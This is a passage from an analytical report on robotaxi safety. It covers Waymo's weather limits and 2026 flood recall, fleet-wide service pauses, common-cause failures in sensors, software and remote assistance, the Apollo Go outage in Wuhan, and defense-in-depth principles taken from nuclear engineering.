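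All of this comes from Waymo, which gives no error rate for its visibility figure. The method is plausible because fog weakens laser light predictably. But lidar models responded very differently to fog in the published comparison described earlier, so tests of other lidars can't show how accurate Waymo's figure is.

Visibility is also a poor predictor of flooding. A street can stay under water for hours after the rain stops, and an unusually high tide can flood a road near the shore on a sunny day. To predict which streets will flood, a company also needs data on drains, ground height and tides.

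### Testing in rain, fog, dust and snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) stated that the company's vehicles could drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. Waymo studies a type of weather, adapts its system, and tests it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. It then opens a service with "clear guidelines" about when the vehicles will operate in local conditions.

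Waymo gives no figures for those guidelines in either post, such as a minimum visibility, maximum rainfall rate or maximum snow depth. Outsiders therefore can't compare the limits with published measurements, such as the detection distances in the fog tests described earlier. Waymo hasn't published equivalent distances for its own sensors.

The evidence on dust is especially thin. Waymo mentions sandstorms without describing how it tested in them. A forecast-based limit might keep vehicles out of a large dust storm, but not out of the sudden dust clouds that trucks raise.

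In 2025, Waymo described driving in snow as a capability still under development. It said it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. Engineers also test the system on closed courses, in situations such as losing traction on ice.

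Tens of thousands of miles is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If Waymo had driven 50,000 representative miles in snow without a serious failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles. Simulation can add many more miles, but the results depend on how accurately it models ice.

### The San Antonio flood and the recall

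On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a federal form for reporting safety defects. The flood then washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). No one was hurt. A crew recovered the car days later, Pope (2026) reported for the television station KSAT.

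Waymo told the regulator that, because of the defect, its vehicles "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads after they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Electrek (2026) wrote that the same thing had happened twice in San Antonio within two weeks, but the filing lists only the April 20 event.

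The vehicle detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Another type of sensor to confirm water on the road would not have helped, because the software already had that information. In the Cruise crash, by contrast, the software never classified or tracked the woman under the car.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty, so it isn't clear why the vehicle would slow but not stop. One possible reason is that most water on roads is shallow, while stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. A designer can compare the two risks. Stopping is the better choice if:

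chance that the water is too deep × harm from entering deep water > harm from a needless stop

If entering deep water is 200 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 0.5%. A system tuned mainly to avoid needless stops could easily have too high a threshold.

Slowing down helps in poor visibility, but it doesn't make deep water safer to enter. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. As a simplified example, a 2,200-kilogram car with a flat, watertight underside of 8 square meters floats when its underside is 27.5 centimeters below the surface. If the underside is 15 centimeters above the road, the car floats in water a little over 40 centimeters deep, whatever its speed. A current can push the car sideways in shallower water, because the tires lose grip as the water lifts it.

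The vehicle may have had enough room to stop. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle traveling at 40 miles per hour stops in about 49 meters. Waymo didn't report how far the vehicle was from the water when it detected it.

Measuring the depth is harder than detecting the water, because muddy water hides the road from cameras and lidar. A vehicle with a detailed map could estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water's edge with the stored height of the road. If the edge is 55 centimeters higher than the lowest point of the road, the water there is about 55 centimeters deep. This estimate would be wrong if the flood had washed part of the road away. Waymo hasn't said whether its vehicles do anything similar.

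### Interim limits and the final remedy

Waymo tightened its operating limits on April 20, the day of the flood, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, so it could apply the new limits that day without waiting for owners to bring them in. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

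Waymo kept robotaxis on the road during the recall. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that service on ordinary streets in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami was continuing on May 21. In San Antonio, Waymo had stopped carrying passengers in late April. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles, but this conflicts with the filing and with reports from the time.

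The interim limits made a vehicle less likely to encounter a flooded road, but they didn't correct how it would respond to one. On May 20, an empty Waymo vehicle in Atlanta drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, but the vehicle reached the water before the service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding, so a limit that depended on those alerts would have come too late.

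TTNews reported in May that Waymo was also working on "additional software safeguards". According to CultureMap, by September the company had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and change the vehicle's navigation. Karlis (2026), in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*, reported on September 17 that passengers were riding again. On October 14, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in the city could use the service.

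It is still unclear whether the September update is the final remedy for the recall. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. No such report appears to be public as of early December 2026. Waymo also hasn't published how often the new software stops for deep water or for harmless puddles.

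### Pausing the service

A service pause is the strictest weather limit. Waymo has used pauses both before and after its vehicles got into trouble:

| Start of pause | Place | Reason given or event before it | Vehicle already in trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | None reported |
| Late April 2026 | San Antonio | Vehicle swept into a creek | Yes |
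| May 21, 2026 | Atlanta | Vehicle stuck on a flooded road | Yes |
| May 21, 2026 | Dallas and Houston | Forecast of severe weather | None reported |
| November 18, 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain and flooded streets | Yes |
| November 23, 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides | Not in this storm |

The Christmas pause was short. Waymo cited the "critical severity" of that morning's warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*), and service was running again by the time Small (2025) wrote *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* the next day. In May, Waymo paused service in Dallas and Houston as a precaution, but paused it in Atlanta only after the vehicle there had entered the water (Quartz, 2026). It also paused service in Austin during the same period of severe weather.

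### The San Francisco storms of November 2026

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of Wednesday, November 18. On Oak Street, beside Golden Gate Park's Panhandle, water spouted from manhole covers and flooded two lanes. A Waymo vehicle stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several robotaxis caused traffic jams that day because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

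The Oak Street vehicle stopped before the water, as the San Antonio vehicle should have done. That was safer for the vehicle but made the traffic worse. Stopping is reasonable when a vehicle can't estimate the water's depth, but the vehicle then needs a way to leave, such as reversing, turning around or taking a path that a remote operator suggests.

Waymo announced the suspension itself, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a registry of AI incidents, reports that service stopped at about 11 a.m. and was still off at 3 p.m. It also lists a second robotaxi, out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo said it had tracked the approaching storm and taken some vehicles off the road before it stopped the service. This probably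 reduced the number of stuck vehicles, but some still got stuck.

The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, and Waymo said it would end when road conditions improved, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Service evidently resumed within days, because on Sunday, November 22, Waymo announced that it would stop service again at 4 a.m. the next day.

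This time Waymo paused service before the storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company's reasons as "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories". An atmospheric river is a long band of very moist air that can bring days of heavy rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year. Forecasters expected the tides to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, with flooding at high tide until at least Thursday.

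Waymo called its decision to pause service proactive. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said Waymo had "agreed" to pause (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*), so the city may have asked for it. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reported that the pause would continue indefinitely, and it's unclear when service resumed.

### How well pauses work as a safety measure

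A pause can prevent a whole class of accidents without any improvement in the vehicles, so it is a reasonable choice while Waymo works on its response to floods. But a pause takes time to carry out. If the longest trips under way have 30 minutes left and the drive to a depot takes another 30, the company has to decide at least an hour before the streets flood, and a cloudburst can overwhelm a city's drains faster than that.

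Waiting for an official alert reduces needless pauses, but some floods will start before the alert, as happened in Atlanta. If alerts came in time for 80% of street floods and Waymo always acted on them, its vehicles would still have to deal with the other 20% themselves. The company could pause earlier, at the first forecast of heavy rain, but in a city with 30 days of heavy rain a year and floods on 3 of them, that would suspend service on 27 days without floods.

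During a pause, some people who rely on the service will stay at home, but others will drive or ride with a human driver. Human drivers also misjudge the depth of floodwater, as Electrek points out, so a pause can move some of the risk to other cars. The November 23 pause probably shifted less risk because officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

Pausing rides may also leave empty vehicles on the road. Both the San Antonio and Atlanta vehicles were empty when they entered the water. By May 13, Waymo's vehicles were driving themselves again in San Antonio, but without passengers, according to Pope. Running empty protects passengers, but a drifting or stalled vehicle can still endanger other people or block an ambulance, so a flood pause has to cover empty vehicles as well to protect everyone.

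Repeated pauses show which conditions a company doesn't yet trust its vehicles to handle alone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather".

This argument applies more strongly to the pauses in San Antonio and Atlanta, which followed failures by the vehicles, than to the November 23 pause. When a city also asks human drivers to stay off the roads, parking robotaxis doesn't show that they are worse than human drivers in a storm.

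## Common causes that remain, in one vehicle and across a fleet

A storm can take a whole robotaxi fleet off the road, but the company usually has some warning and can choose when to stop. Many other common causes come without warning. Some are in parts that a single vehicle's sensors share, such as a mount, clock, power supply or map. Others arise because thousands of vehicles run the same software and depend on the same remote staff.

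### Mounts and calibration

Cameras and lidars work on different principles, but one bracket on the roof can hold both. Suppose a low branch hits the bracket and turns it by 1 degree in yaw, which means to the left or right. Each sensor still works perfectly, but the software now places everything slightly to one side:

sideways error = distance × tan(yaw error)

At 50 meters, this gives the 0.9-meter error mentioned earlier, enough to make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the sidewalk.

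Comparing the camera with the lidar doesn't reveal the error, because the bent roof bracket has turned both by the same angle. The vehicle's own motion provides a better test. If the vehicle drives straight for 20 meters, a parked car should come 20 meters closer without moving sideways. With the bracket bent, the car also appears to move about 35 centimeters to one side. The wheel and inertial sensors that measure the vehicle's motion aren't on the bracket, so they don't share the error.

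A different problem arises if a loose bolt lets only the camera turn. Suppose that the standard deviation of a pedestrian's measured sideways position at 50 meters is 0.3 meters for the camera and 0.1 meters for the lidar. The mismatch formula used in sensor fusion gives about 2.8 for a 1-degree turn, just below the threshold of 3, so the software still records one pedestrian. A 1.5-degree turn gives 4.1, and the software records two. A two-sensor confirmation rule would then discard both records, even though the camera and the lidar each detected the pedestrian.

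Heat can make the calibration of both radars and lidars drift, according to studies that Possenti and colleagues cite. The two may drift by different amounts or in different directions, but a hot afternoon can make both less accurate at once.

Separate mounts reduce the risk from a knock, but not from heat. They also do not protect against calibration errors at the depot. If technicians calibrate every vehicle against a target that is misaligned by 1 degree, the whole fleet leaves with the same error.

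### Clocks and data timing

If one sensor's clock is wrong, the software may detect the error because that sensor's data disagree with the others'. An error in a clock shared by all the outside sensors causes no such disagreement.

Suppose this shared clock is 50 milliseconds off from the clock of the inertial sensors that measure how fast the vehicle is turning. A vehicle might turn a city corner at 20 degrees per second, or 1 degree in 50 milliseconds. Objects 50 meters away would then appear about 0.9 meters out of place, as with the bent mount. The error disappears when the road straightens, and a technician who inspects the mounts at the depot will find nothing wrong.

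An overloaded computer can also delay the data from every sensor. At 25 meters per second, a vehicle travels 2.5 meters during an extra 100-millisecond delay. Designers can have the vehicle compare two clocks against each other, and it can slow down whenever the timestamps show that its newest data are too old.

### Power, cooling and washer fluid

If two independent channels each fail once in 10,000 hours and stay failed for one hour, the earlier formula gives a joint failure about once in 50 million hours. If both also depend on one power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, the supply causes 500 times as many joint failures as coincidence. The beta factor is then about 9%, and better sensors can't reduce the failures that the supply causes. Waymo's list of backups includes independent power sources for this reason.

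Separate power supplies help only if the wiring is separate too. Possenti and colleagues' catalog includes connectors that vibrate loose and interrupt power or data. A loose connector that serves several sensors can cut them all off.

Cooling is easier to overlook. The computer that combines the sensor data gives off a lot of heat, and processors typically slow down when they get too hot. If a fan fails on a summer day in Phoenix, the sensors may keep working while the computer falls behind, causing the same kind of delay as an overload. A temperature alarm can give the vehicle time to pull over before that happens.

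If one tank and pump supply all the washers, a frozen hose can leave every camera and lidar dirty. A depot can cause the same fault across a fleet by filling the tanks with summer fluid just before the first frost. A second pump wouldn't help if the fluid is wrong, but a test spray before each vehicle leaves the depot would probably reveal the problem.

### The fusing network and its training data

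In a vehicle with joint fusion, the sensors share the network that merges their data. If that network's training examples include few overturned vehicles, for instance, it may handle an overturned truck badly even though the camera, lidar and radar all detect it clearly.

Researchers have made physical objects whose shapes cause both camera and lidar detectors to miss them. Later work found that misleading the camera alone can defeat some networks that fuse camera and lidar data.

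These objects show that software can miss an object even when both sensors are working. They were designed as attacks, so they don't show how often software misses ordinary objects in both sensors' data.

Shared misses are also hard to find afterwards. A company can search its recordings for moments when the camera and lidar software disagreed and use them as new training examples, but this search won't find objects that both missed. Searching for objects that appeared suddenly at close range would find some of these cases, because the software often detects up close what it missed from farther away.

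The main remedy is separate detection software, trained on separate data, as in BMW's separate channels.

### A map error and a utility pole

All of a vehicle's sensors can depend on the same map. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the vehicle but injured no one. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), its vehicles could have such a collision if four things were true:

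- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the vehicle steer around it.

The filing doesn't define the damage score. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do, used so that a vehicle doesn't brake hard for a plastic bag. The software must have detected the pole to give it a score, so confirmation from another type of sensor probably wouldn't have prevented the crash unless that sensor's data had also changed the score.

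Either the map or the score could have kept the vehicle away from the pole, but the two protections may not have been very independent. A pole inside a drivable alley is unusual both for someone drawing road edges and for software that has mostly encountered poles behind curbs.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, also stresses the combination of causes. In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), he guesses that the vehicle could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, but that the map made the space around the pole look safe for pulling over. He asks how the low score got through Waymo's reviews, simulations and road tests.

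Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had both updates by June 6, 16 days after the crash. Correcting only the map would have left the vehicles at risk of hitting any other pole whose edge was missing from the map.

### Other recalls for software that mishandled what it sensed

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so that part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and no one was hurt.

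Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to an incorrect prediction of how the towed pickup would move. The shared element was the prediction software. More diverse sensors could have measured the pickup's position more exactly, but the Waymo vehicle would still have had to predict where the pickup would go next.

Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", which may well be true. If the chance of one were 1 in a million trips and encounters were independent, two in the same city within minutes would be an extraordinary coincidence. These two were not independent, because the same tow truck drove past two vehicles with the same flaw. A fleet's risk from a rare object therefore depends on both how rare the object is and how many of the fleet's vehicles it passes.

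Waymo updated the software on all 444 affected systems between December 20 and January 12. The two collisions were only minutes apart, too close together for a software fix to prevent the second. A fast warning to nearby vehicles to avoid the truck might have prevented it, if the first vehicle had recognized what it had hit.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA cited 7 such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about 9 more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but does not say which applied to each.

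A chain across a driveway is thin, so it produces few lidar points and only a faint line in a camera image. Another radar or a sharper lidar might have prevented some of the collisions in this recall where detection was the problem. Where the vehicle did detect the chain, it needed software that treated the chain as a barrier.

| Problem | Systems recalled | First known event | Whole fleet updated |
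|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | December 11, 2023 | January 12, 2024 |
| Utility pole | 672 | May 21, 2024 | June 6, 2024 |
| Chains and gates | 1,212 | December 4, 2022 | December 26, 2024 |

All three filings list the estimated share of recalled systems with the defect as 100%. Waymo took about two years to correct the problem with chains and gates, and even then said only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of collisions with them.

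In a December 2025 school-bus recall, as in the 2026 flood recall, vehicles responded wrongly to something they had detected. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing.

### A fleet of copies

A flaw in shared software does more harm as the fleet grows. A flaw that causes one collision a month among 444 vehicles would cause one every three or four days among the 3,791 in the flood recall, if each vehicle drove the same amount. But developers also learn from each collision and can correct every vehicle with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

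Failures that seem minor in one vehicle can become serious when they happen in many vehicles at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis spends 1 minute in every 1,000 stuck in traffic. If they get stuck independently, an average of one is stuck at any moment, and the chance that 10 or more are stuck at once is about 1 in 9 million. If they all depend on one server that fails for 1 minute in every 1,000, all 1,000 get stuck together. The average time each vehicle spends stuck is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at that average couldn't tell the two fleets apart.

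Vehicles with the same sensors can also interfere with one another. Possenti and colleagues list lidar crosstalk, in which one lidar picks up another's pulses, and mutual interference between radars. Both are more likely where many robotaxis gather, such as in a traffic jam or outside a depot.

A company can stage its updates, installing them on a few vehicles first, so that a new mistake doesn't reach every vehicle at once. Suppose it has 4,000 vehicles that each drive 150 miles a day, and a new version causes one serious error every 100,000 miles. The update would cause about six errors a day if installed on the whole fleet, but only about one every eight days if installed on 80 vehicles. With those 80 vehicles, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error within 25 days.

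The trial group is too small to reveal a much rarer flaw quickly. If the error occurs once in 10 million miles, 80 vehicles would take more than two years, on average, to produce one, while the full fleet would produce one about every 17 days. Staging therefore protects a fleet mainly against common flaws. It also delays urgent corrections, so a company may have to choose between leaving most of its vehicles exposed to an old flaw for longer and exposing all of them to a possible new one.

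### Wuhan: at least 100 vehicles stop

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan and couldn't move. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

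The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other drivers had run into some of the stopped cars. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. The car stopped on an elevated part of the city's Third Ring Road. Its doors worked, but the passenger stayed inside because of the heavy traffic.

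The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause, and there is no more specific official explanation. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger's screen reported a fault in the driving system, but customer service told the same passenger that the network had failed.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the vehicles and Baidu's backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software (Wang). A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that a lost link to the cloud triggered the stops, but gives no source. FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the specific cause by early September. Wuhan's transport authority promised in April to publish the results of its investigation, but no final official finding appears to be public as of early December 2026.

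So many vehicles stopping together strongly suggests a shared cause, whether in the network, the backend or the software. Nobody has reported that cameras, lidars or radars failed. If the network link failed, more types of sensor would not have restored it, but the existing sensors could have guided each car to the roadside, which Zhu said would be the ideal response. The stranded passenger's car left the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, so that car could still move.

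A local fallback would let a vehicle keep driving after it loses its link, without any outside connection. At 15 meters per second, it would cover 2.7 kilometers in three minutes, often enough to leave an elevated road, but it may need remote help on the way. If each vehicle needs help once an hour on average (an invented figure), about 5 of every 100 cars that lost the link would need it during those three minutes and get stuck, instead of all 100.

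A draft Chinese standard would similarly require a vehicle to control itself sensibly with its local systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网's commentary. The government published the draft for comment from June 17 to 24 and proposed that it take effect on July 1, 2027 (新华网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026)).

The stoppage also affected companies whose vehicles had kept working. China stopped issuing new licenses for Level 4 vehicles and asked local governments to conduct safety checks, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026)). Some cities later resumed issuing permits, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. Baidu's service returned to three Wuhan districts around the start of August, about four months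 after the stoppage (凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)).

### San Francisco: the power cut and the queue for remote help

The cause of Waymo's stoppages in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, is much better documented. A power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles went through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

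According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some vehicles waited at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it can include ordinary traffic delays.

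A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can form suddenly. Suppose 800 vehicles normally need confirmation once an hour each, and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. Four or five agents can handle this, so a staff of 15 has plenty to spare. In a power cut, each vehicle needs confirmation after every 12 minutes of driving. The staff can answer 45 requests a minute, so each vehicle gets an answer once every:

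800 ÷ 45 = 17.8 minutes

Of this, 12 minutes is driving, a third of a minute is the answer, and the remaining 5.4 minutes is waiting. At any moment, about 245 of the 800 vehicles are in the queue. The queue would almost disappear with 30 agents, or with the original 15 if each vehicle sent requests half as often.

The vehicles shared the rule that made them request confirmation and the limited number of people who could answer. In a camera image, a dark signal looks much like one that the camera can't capture clearly, and lidar and radar can't resolve the ambiguity. Better sensors might have helped some vehicles judge an intersection with more confidence, but information that the whole district has lost power resolves this doubt better than another sensor would.

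Waymo has set up alerts for a sudden rise in vehicle requests about dark traffic signals, so it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as having no power, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. This is a sensible change, but it adds a possible source of error that the vehicles share. If someone marked the wrong district, every vehicle there could too readily treat a working light as dark.

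Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The power had been out for hours before the requests surged, which supports his view. But the confirmation rule was part of the cars' design, and Waymo acknowledged that the rule dated from its early deployment and needed refining for a larger fleet.

The power cut also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company began sending cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests, not to lost connections, but a longer outage could cut vehicles off from remote staff. Adding staff would not help then, and the vehicles would need a local fallback.

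### Effects on emergency services

The backlog affected people outside the vehicles, according to city records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same commission, identifies 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

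Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The same event had overloaded both the Waymo staff who helped the vehicles and those who answered the city's calls about them.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension stops new trips, but it doesn't free a vehicle already waiting at an intersection, and vehicles returning to a depot may have to cross more intersections with dark signals. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the company and its remote staff treat each vehicle as independent.

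At a March 2026 hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, said first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The city wants companies to prepare emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies.

California's new rules address part of the problem. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also set standards for remote staff (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Answering in 30 seconds would have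 saved the dispatchers hours on hold. But if the remote staff are overloaded, a vehicle that can't move without their answer can't leave when officials order it to.

Spare staff therefore improve safety, but they are expensive if they are idle on most days. Staff who serve different cities could cover for one another if the emergency is local. A cheaper first step is to have vehicles send fewer requests for help and to give each one a safe place to wait, such as a side street before the intersection.

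### Three vehicles in one construction closure

In November 2026, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Starting November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)).

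Waymo said the incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo must show that its vehicles can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can resume driverless freeway driving in California (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The company planned to continue freeway testing with a trained specialist on board (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

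Neither the DMV nor Waymo has published a technical cause for the November incidents, but Waymo gave causes for an earlier series. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 cases in which vehicles drove into closed freeway construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the vehicles "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". In the Bay Area, the software either prioritized avoiding other hazards or didn't properly recognize the construction zone. The November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, but that doesn't prove the causes were the same.

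The three vehicles at Burlingame most obviously shared their software, though a map that lacked the closure could also have affected them all. Whether other sensors could have helped depends on the cause. Lidar can detect cones and barriers in the dark, so it could have helped if the cameras missed them, but it can't read a sign that says a ramp is closed. If the software detected the closure but prioritized something else, as in some of the May cases, no additional sensor would have corrected that choice.

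Vehicles in one fleet share a design, so when three of them make the same mistake at one place, their agreement is little more evidence than one vehicle's judgment. Following another robotaxi through a gap in the cones gives a vehicle no independent evidence that the road is open. If the company quickly recognizes that the first vehicle has entered a closed road, it can close that stretch to the rest of the fleet through the map, even before engineers know the cause.

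Each vehicle could also carry a separate program, written and trained independently of the main software, that only detects closed roads and blocks any path that enters one. It would need its own information about closures, or it would miss the same closures as the main system, and it would have to raise very few false alarms.

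## The vehicle's protections as defense in depth

The protections described so far work in sequence. Weather limits keep a vehicle off the road in weather it can't handle, its sensors back each other up if conditions worsen anyway, and if they fall short the vehicle slows down or stops. How much safety the sequence adds depends on whether each protection still works after the one before it has failed, a question nuclear engineers have studied for decades.

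### Five levels from nuclear power

Reactor designers began by putting several physical barriers between radioactive material and the public, such as the metal cladding around the fuel and the containment building. They later added successive levels of protection to keep those barriers intact. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists five:

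1. Cautious design and good construction prevent failures and keep the plant running normally.
2. Monitoring and control systems detect failures and correct abnormal operation.
3. Safety systems control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Staff limit the damage from more severe accidents and try to keep radioactive material inside the plant.
5. Authorities outside the plant protect the public, for example by evacuating people.

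The IAEA's guide for new plants quotes the agency's design rule that the levels "shall be independent as far as practicable". According to the guide, full independence may be hard to achieve. Equipment shared between levels and common causes of failure, such as a design mistake, can compromise it. Fires, floods and earthquakes are especially dangerous because they can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to control it.

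Successive levels differ from parallel redundancy. If a reactor has two emergency pumps in case one breaks, both do the same job at the third level. The second makes that level more reliable but doesn't add another. A vehicle's cameras, lidars and radars are similarly parallel, whereas a backup stop is a later level that matters only if sensing or driving has already gone wrong. Independence between levels doesn't replace independence between the redundant parts within one level, according to IAEA slides, so a vehicle needs both.

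For successive levels, the probability of harm is:

P(harm) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first has failed) × P(third fails | first two have failed) × …

These conditional probabilities can be much higher than the averages. In the earlier fog example, two sensors both missed an object about once in 10,000 encounters overall, but once in 100 in dense fog. If a weather limit fails because fog arrived early, the vehicle is in dense fog, so the higher rate applies. Using the average rate would understate the risk by a factor of 100.

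Like independent channels, independent levels need much less testing. According to the IAEA, if a reactor's levels are independent, each part needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check against past experience. To keep this advantage, engineers have to test each level in the conditions that defeat the one before it. For a vehicle, that means testing the sensors in fog that the weather limit should have kept the vehicle out of, and testing a pullover with some sensors already blocked.

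### The vehicle's levels

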